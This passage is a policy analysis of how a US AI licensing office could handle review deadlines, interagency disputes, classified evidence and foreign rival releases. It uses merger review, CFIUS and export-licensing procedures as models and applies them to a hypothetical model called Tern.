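A later lawsuit is a poor substitute for an early review. Before Congress created the merger review system in 1976, companies often completed harmful mergers before officials could study them, and courts were reluctant to break up the merged companies. An AI agency would face a harder problem with published weights, because no court could reverse their release.

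The 30-day wait can also be extended. Companies can withdraw a filing and submit it again, known as "pull and refile", which starts a new 30-day wait. According to an FTC article, the extra time can help staff avoid or narrow a second request, although it guarantees nothing. Companies can do this once without paying another fee. The FTC (2025) requires them to withdraw before the first wait ends and before a second request arrives, and to refile within two business days. The initial wait can therefore last about 60 days without anyone missing a deadline.

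The agencies can also end the wait early for harmless deals. Companies asked for this in 911 deals in fiscal 2025 and got it in 265. Over the previous three years, the agencies had agreed to it only eight times. AI developers could not safely plan on early decisions if officials were free to stop granting them.

### How CFIUS uses escalation

CFIUS resembles a layered AI review more closely, because several departments have to reach one decision about national security. Treasury chairs the committee, which has 45 days for a review and, if necessary, another 45 for an investigation. The chair can extend the investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If the committee sends the case to the President, he has 15 days to decide. The process can therefore take up to 120 days, not counting pauses and small adjustments for weekends.

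If the committee's members cannot agree on a recommendation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Completion or termination of investigation and report to the President* requires the chair to send the President their differing views, so a divided committee cannot simply keep the company waiting.

In 2025 CFIUS handled 347 deals, of which 140 used a short form with a 30-day limit and 207 used a full notice. It investigated 114 of the full notices and extended eight of those investigations. Two cases led to a presidential decision. Over ten years, 2,263 notices led to nine presidential decisions, so escalation rarely takes up the President's time, partly because some companies gave up before their case reached him.

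Cases that closed in the first stage took 45.4 days on average, so hardly any finished early. The short form averaged 30.1 days, also almost exactly the limit. A legal maximum can easily become the normal length of a review, so in the Tern example Congress should expect the health department to use all 60 of its days unless someone has a reason to press for a faster decision.

Companies withdraw and refile CFIUS notices more often than one would expect from these averages. They withdrew 61 of the 207 notices in 2025 and later refiled 51 of them. The share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). A company that refiles after a full 90 days may wait 180 days or more, even though each filing stays within its time limit.

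Not all of this is evasion, since in most cases CFIUS had already told the companies that their deal posed a security risk, and they wanted time to consider CFIUS's conditions. But a company that declines to refile may have its case sent to the President, so it has little freedom to refuse. The practice lets both sides avoid a decision that neither is ready for, but it makes the legal deadline nearly meaningless. An AI office should count days from the first filing for a model, even if the developer withdraws and files again.

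Escalation can also produce a quick decision of doubtful quality. In December 2024, CFIUS could not agree on whether to let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. Khalil (2024) reported that the case therefore went to President Biden, who already opposed the deal. According to press reports cited by the law firm Linklaters, the US Trade Representative and the Secretary of Energy were among the opponents, while Defense, Justice, State and Treasury did not share their objections. Biden received the case on December 23 and blocked the deal on January 3, according to Cleary Trade Watch.

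The process met its deadline, but the person who broke the tie had taken a public position before seeing the committee's report. After a new review, President Trump allowed the purchase in June 2025 under a security agreement. A developer with powerful friends or enemies could expect similar reversals if the White House settled every dispute over an AI model.

### Matching the rule to the release

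The harm from a mistaken approval depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model, so no single rule suits every AI application. The Tern design therefore uses all three rules.

- **Small change to a hosted model:** Silence counts as approval after five business days. The office can still order the developer to restore the old version.
- **New hosted model:** A late case goes to the head of the late agency, who has seven days to deliver the finding or explain in writing why there is none. The licensing office then decides on the evidence it has.
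- **Published weights:** The developer waits until every reviewer has finished. The office must publish the name of the late agency and the reason for the delay.

If the health department had missed its deadline on May 7, its head would have had until May 14 to respond, and Northfield would have had a decision by May 21, after 81 days. If the office still lacked a complete biology finding, it could have licensed Tern with all advanced biology questions blocked, which is safer than assuming the finding would have been favorable. A developer that wanted to publish Tern's weights would have no such protection against a slow agency, and some useful open models would probably come out months late.

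### When the agencies disagree

Suppose the NSA recommends against licensing Tern because Tern finds software flaws faster than any licensed model, while the licensing office thinks that defenders would benefit more than attackers. If the design required the NSA's concurrence, the office could not license Tern. If the office only has to consult the NSA, it can overrule the recommendation, but the NSA needs a way to challenge a decision that it considers dangerous.

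Export licensing has an elaborate procedure for such disputes. Commerce has 9 days to send an application to the other departments, which have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the chair of an operating committee decides within 14 days. A department that objects has 5 days to appeal to a more senior committee, which votes within 11 days, and it can then appeal to a board of department heads on the same schedule. A department that still objects has 5 days to write to the President. These steps add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving a case or sending it to the President, although the count pauses for reasons such as missing information and checks on foreign buyers.

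The first stage still works in much the same way, according to *Operating Committee (OC)*, a page from BIS, the Commerce bureau that handles export licenses. Applicants can speak to the committee in person, but a former chair wrote in an article published by Bass, Berry & Sims that companies can find it frustrating how little they can see of the process. Northfield would therefore receive both agencies' arguments and a written answer to its own, except for any classified details.

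The Tern design uses a shorter version. The office has to decide by May 14 in any case. The NSA then has three days to appeal to a board of five senior officials, from the licensing office and the Commerce, Defense, Health and Homeland Security departments. The board votes within a week, so Northfield gets a final answer by May 24, after 84 days. The board could approve Tern for trusted defenders first and for everyone else a month later.

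The design does not guarantee that the best-informed agency will prevail. Four officials who know little about hacking could outvote the one whose department runs the NSA. Requiring the majority to answer the NSA's evidence in writing would make a careless vote less likely. Only a veto would fully prevent the department from being outvoted, but it would also let one cautious agency stop any model. The president could also pressure the board's members, so leaving him out of the formal procedure would not keep politics out entirely.

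### When the evidence is classified

Suppose the NSA finds that Tern can break into a common type of network equipment through a flaw the government has kept secret. If officials identified the flaw to Northfield, they might reveal how American intelligence agencies gain access to foreign networks.

In the *Ralls* wind farm case, the company won the right to answer the unclassified evidence, which suggests a minimum standard. Ralls had already met officials and given them information, but the court found this inadequate because the company "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to the government's concerns (quoted in Squire Patton Boggs, 2014).

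The NSA would therefore have to give Northfield an unclassified statement specific enough to act on. If the NSA said that Tern can break into network equipment in ways that no licensed model can, Northfield could run its own tests, add a filter or offer to restrict that ability to approved customers. Saying only that Tern poses a cyber risk would be useless. An independent examiner with a security clearance would also check the full evidence and report to the board. A refusal that depended on classified evidence would expire after 90 days unless the board renewed it.

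Northfield still could not challenge the NSA's test properly. For example, the testers might have given Tern tools that ordinary users lack, and the company would have to rely on the examiner to notice. So some wrongful refusals would stand. The government would also give up some secrecy, because foreign intelligence services could learn roughly where to look from even a careful public statement.

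### When a rival abroad releases a similar model

On April 20, while the health department is still testing Tern, a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that it describes as equally capable. Northfield asks for immediate approval, arguing that the delay now protects nobody.

The office should not take either company's word for this, so it gives its testers ten days to run the same tests on the foreign model. If that model matches Tern in both hacking and biology, refusing Tern would do little to keep those abilities from attackers, and the office could approve it on April 30, two weeks ahead of schedule. If the foreign model matches Tern only in hacking, the biology review continues, but the office could let Northfield launch with advanced biology questions blocked.

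Models with similar scores can pose different levels of danger. The foreign model might need computers that few people can afford, while anyone could use Tern through a web browser, so the comparison has to include the cost and skill needed to use each model. Northfield would also keep its filters and monitoring after an early approval, since they cost little compared with the harm they might prevent and the foreign model has no equivalent.

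By shortening its review, the office lets the least careful developer in the world influence the American standard. Each foreign release makes the next dangerous model look like a smaller step, even if the total danger keeps growing. If the office refused to adjust, Northfield would lose customers, and defenders would have to wait for a tool that attackers could already match. The ten-day comparison would also take testers away from the biology review, so if the two models turned out to differ, Tern's decision could come after May 14.
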